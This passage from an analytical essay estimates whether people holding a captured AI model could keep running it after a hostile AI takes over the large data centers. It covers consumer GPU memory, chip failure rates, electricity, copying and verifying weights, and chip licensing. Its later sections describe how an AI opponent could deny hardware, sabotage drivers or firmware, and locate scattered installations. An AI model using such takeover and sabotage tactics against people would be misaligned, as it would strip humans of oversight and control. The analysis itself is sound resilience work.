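A server could also fail before finishing a research programme that would take it almost five years. Epoch AI puts the typical life of NVIDIA's AI chips at three to six years. After losing the data centers, the holders would have only the machines that already existed elsewhere, plus any parts they could take from broken ones.

### Hardware outside the large data centers

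Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. A chip twice as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic counts as two. Everyone except the five companies therefore owned about 5.8 million H100-equivalents.

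If these were all H100s, they would fill 725,000 eight-chip servers with 640 GB of memory each. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 600 GB at roughly 4 bits per weight, so each server would have just enough memory for one copy of the complete weights, which can serve several conversations.

But much of that hardware is also in large data centers. xAI's two Colossus sites had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and rental companies such as CoreWeave own many more. There seems to be no public count of the servers in universities and ordinary companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of chips to "Other" customers without a full breakdown. If small server rooms held 1 percent of the world total, which is only a guess, they would have 25,000 eight-chip servers.

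Gaming cards are far more numerous. Peddie (2026), in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, forecasts that 193 million graphics cards for PCs will be in use by 2030. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, surveys its users' computers every month. In November 2026, 35.0 percent had 8 GB of graphics memory, 20.8 percent had 12 GB, 17.1 percent had 16 GB and 2.3 percent had 24 GB, according to ITHome's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026). If Peddie's 193 million cards had the same mix, and the remaining quarter had no memory at all, their total would be

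193 million × (0.350 × 8 + 0.208 × 12 + 0.171 × 16 + 0.023 × 24) GB ≈ 1.66 billion GB.

That is about as much memory as 20 million H100s have. The table shows how many copies of the one-trillion-parameter model each stock could hold if the owners could combine all their memory perfectly.

| Stock | Memory | Upper limit on copies |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips not owned by the five largest companies | 464 million GB | 725,000 |
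| The same, if small server rooms hold 1% of the world total | 16 million GB | 25,000 |
| All 193 million graphics cards | 1.66 billion GB | 2.8 million |
| Only the cards with 24 GB | 107 million GB | 180,000 |
| Every 100,000 Mac Studios with 512 GB | 51 million GB | 50,000 |

The last row is hypothetical, because Apple does not publish how many it has sold. Two such Macs can hold the model.

Steam's survey figures for gaming cards are unreliable. The share of Steam computers with 24 GB of graphics memory fell from 5.4 to 2.3 percent in one month, and the share with 16 GB fell by more than 9 percentage points. People cannot have replaced that many cards in a month, although ITHome takes the changes as a sign that new mainstream cards are spreading. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026) notes that the survey is voluntary, so the results depend on who takes part. HotHardware's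 *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story* suggests that Steam sometimes counts a computer's main memory as graphics memory.

Peddie's 193 million is probably too high as well. He assumed that shipments would shrink by 2.5 percent per year. A few months later, in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026), he expected them to shrink by 9.1 percent per year, from 44.8 million cards in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028.

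The real number of copies would be far lower than any of these limits, mainly because the cards are in different homes. One copy would need 75 cards with 8 GB each. With the same delays and reliability as the chain of 16 households described earlier, a chain of 75 would take at least 3 seconds per token and would work only 22 percent of the time. The cards also come from three manufacturers with different software, and most owners would have other uses for their computers or would not know that anyone needed their cards.

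A home computer could instead run the model from its own disk, as the WASTE engine does with Kimi K3. Nearly half of the computers in Valve's survey have more than 1 TB of storage, although the most common amount of free space is 100 to 249 GB. Millions of people might have room for the 600 GB file if they deleted some games. But Willison's laptop, which had far more memory than most, ran a model of this size at only 1.7 tokens per second.

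It seems plausible that thousands of fairly fast copies, and many more slow ones, could run outside the large data centers. Most of the fast ones would be on university and company servers, which strangers could not readily use.

### Failures and spare parts

Data-center operators often count failures, but their figures rarely show how many chips fail permanently. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 GPUs that averaged at best 56.6 hours between failures, or about 155 failures per year, which is 5 for every 100 GPUs. It also reports that Meta had to restart training of its OPT-175B model more than 105 times in about two months on 992 chips. That rate equals about 64 restarts per year for every 100 chips, but Meta did not lose most of its chips, because software errors and brief faults also stop a training run.

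*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures while running a model, reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent per month, and that the vendor had to repair many of the failures. The paper doesn't specify whether these rates are for chips or whole servers. The holders of a captured model would have no vendor to call, so these failures might be permanent.

If a fraction r of the working cards fails permanently in each period, N cards shrink after t periods to

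N × (1 − r)ᵗ.

For 1,000 cards without replacements, this gives:

| Permanent failures | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% per year | 950 | 857 | 774 |
| 2% per month | 785 | 483 | 298 |
| 5% per month | 540 | 158 | 46 |

The first row is probably the most accurate, though it may still be too pessimistic because it counts every failure in the 3,000-GPU cluster as a dead card. The last two rows would apply only if IBM's percentages referred to single cards and nobody could repair any of them. None of the rows accounts for cards failing more often as they age.

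The ability to move working cards between servers would matter as much as the failure rate. A stock of 1,000 cards fills 125 eight-card servers. If 5 percent of the cards failed each year, only 16 servers would still have all eight original cards after five years. If technicians could swap cards between servers, the 774 surviving cards would fill 96. Groups with only one server each would be worse off than a group with many in one place. A single server has a one in three chance of losing at least one card in its first year, and without a spare it could no longer run K3 at full quality with the usual software. The holders could then use a compressed version that fits on four cards.

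*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, also published as *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. GPU memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware. The most vulnerable part was a small processor that manages the GPU. It is built into the chip, so the holders could not replace it separately. The study projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent more hardware than the work requires. At that rate, a group with ten servers would keep one or two in reserve.

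Chips may keep working for longer than the three-to-six-year service life suggests. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the exact figures are controversial. Companies also have a reason to retire working chips, because newer ones do more with the same electricity. The holders would keep using an old chip for as long as it ran.

### New chips and memory

People without data centers could not make new accelerators. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading ones, and its most advanced factories depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that accelerators need. SK Hynix alone has about 57 percent of that market and 32 percent of the market for computer memory as a whole, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026).

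Memory chips are already scarce, even without a takeover. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in August 2026 that he expected the shortage to last until the end of 2030, according to *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* (2026) reports that in July he predicted 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history. The bank UBS expects a shortage until at least mid-2028.

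Kwak's forecast deserves some suspicion because his company earns more when buyers fear a shortage, but his customers are acting on it. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. New supply is also slow to arrive. The chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said it takes at least four to five years to secure more of the silicon wafers used to make memory chips.

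The shortage matters to the holders because it reduces how much hardware people buy before a takeover. *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) reports that AI data centers have absorbed a growing share of memory production. Shipments of graphics cards fell by 9.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average rise of 13.6 percent for that quarter over ten years. Peddie adds that manufacturers may stop increasing the memory on each card, and memory is what the holders need most. The research firm Gartner expected consumers to keep their PCs 20 percent longer by the end of 2026, so more old machines will stay in use, but few of them have much memory.

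Meanwhile, the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. If both trends continue, the later a takeover happens, the smaller the holders' share of the world's hardware will be.

### Electricity

Electricity is a much smaller problem for a small installation than for a data center. The table compares several loads running day and night, using two rules of thumb: a 400-watt solar panel gets the equivalent of four hours of full sun per day, which yields 1.6 kilowatt-hours, and a diesel generator burns 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour. Only the last row includes cooling.

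| Load | Power | Solar panels | Diesel per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laptop | about 0.1 kW | 2 | 1 litre |
| Four Mac Studios | up to 1 kW | 15 | 7 litres |
| One server with eight B300s | 14 kW | 210 | 100 litres |
| 80 RTX 5090 cards | 46 kW | 690 | 330 litres |
| A data center the size of Colossus 1 | about 330,000 kW | 5 million | 2.4 million litres |

The figure for the gaming cards assumes 575 watts per card, from D-Central's *AI GPU Database*, and leaves out the rest of the computer. The last row is an estimate for Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. It assumes about 1.1 kilowatts for each, based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which gives 1.9 gigawatts for the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

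Fifteen panels fit on the roof of a house. The 210 panels for the server would cover about 400 square metres, and the server would also need a large battery to run through the night. In a northern winter, the panels might produce only a quarter as much electricity. A diesel generator takes up less space, but the holders would have to find about 3,000 litres of fuel a month.

They could also run the server for only part of the day. A 20,000-token answer from K3 takes about 0.7 kilowatt-hours, so a single panel and a battery could supply enough energy for two answers a day. Loading the model takes extra energy each time, so they could save energy by collecting questions and running them together.

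A large data center has no such option. Running one the size of Colossus 1 on diesel would take about 80 road tankers of fuel a day, so it depends on power stations, high-voltage lines or gas pipelines. When the world's AI chips reached the equivalent of 15 million H100s, they needed over 10 gigawatts in total, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If people still controlled the power supply, the systems in the data centers would be more vulnerable to losing it than the people holding the captured model, though an opponent able to take over the data centers would presumably have anticipated this.

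### Copying the weights

K3's 1.56 TB file takes about 35 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second line, and about a week at the 20 megabits per second that many home connections offer for uploads. A compressed 27-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes at 100 megabits per second. K3's file fits on a 2 TB hard disk, which sold for less than $100 before the shortage, and handing over the disk may be quicker than sending the file.

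If everyone who had the file sent it to one more person every 35 hours, a single copy would become 1,024 copies in about two weeks. Storing them would take 1,024 cheap disks, but running them all at full quality would take more than 8,000 B300s and about 14 megawatts. The weights would therefore probably survive in many places where nobody could run them.

A copy of the model would still be useful to a group whose server broke down. The group could take its disk to another group with a working server, or store it at no cost until hardware turned up. The group would need more than one copy because disks also fail.

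The holders would also need to know that a copy was genuine. An opponent could spread altered weights that behaved normally in most conversations but gave bad advice on certain subjects. The holders could detect this with a cryptographic checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one bit of the file does. They would need to have the correct checksum from a source they trust, ideally from before the takeover. A matching checksum would prove only that the file is the one the developer released, and that model could still be misaligned.

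### How an opponent could deny hardware

An opponent that controlled the chip factories could stop deliveries, leaving the holders with the hardware they already had. If it controlled the networks, it could interrupt downloads and disconnect home computers linked together to run the model. To do physical damage, it would need machines it could direct or people willing to act for it, and it is hard to say how many it would have.

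An opponent could also interfere through the software that chips depend on. An accelerator needs a driver, the program through which the operating system uses it, and firmware, the software stored on the device itself. Manufacturers distribute updates for both. An opponent in control of those updates could disable machines, slow them down, or make them produce subtly wrong results, which would be harder to notice. Machines that already work don't usually need an update to keep working, but a replacement part or a new model might.

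Several proposals would build controls into the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. Some researchers want to go further, with chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their licence. The aim is to keep chips away from unauthorised users and to let governments halt dangerous AI projects, a power Barnett also wants them to have.

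These licences could help or hurt the holders, depending on who controlled them. If the opponent obtained the keys that sign the licences, it could keep its own chips running and let everyone else's expire. If the licensing authority disappeared, all licensed chips, inside and outside the data centers, would stop at the next renewal. If people kept the keys, they could shut down the opponent's chips by refusing to renew the licences. That would help them far more than a captured model would, because the opponent has thousands of times as many chips to lose. But it requires controls that a very capable AI system with physical access to the chips could not remove, and nobody has shown that such controls exist.

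Older chips without these controls would keep running in all three cases, so a licensing rule that applied only to new chips would make old H100s and gaming cards more valuable to the holders.

### Finding small installations

An opponent might be unable to find most small installations. A cluster of four Macs uses less electricity than many electric heaters, and even the 14-kilowatt server uses no more than a small business might. The machines are in many countries and have unconnected owners. Epoch AI's researchers study this full time, yet the large data centers they have located hold only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and their estimates for China leave out smuggled chips.

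However, Epoch AI works mostly from public documents and analysts' estimates, while an opponent that had broken into manufacturers and internet providers could read sales records, warranty claims and logs of software downloads. Servers with eight B300s are expensive and come from few suppliers, so a list of buyers would be fairly short. A list of gaming card owners would have tens of millions of names, most of them people who had nothing to do with a captured model.

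Vermeer's doubts about hunting down a rogue AI also apply to an AI system hunting scattered people, since it would be uncertain of having found them all. But it would not need to find them all, because most small installations would be too slow to threaten it. It could concentrate on the few thousand servers that were fast enough.
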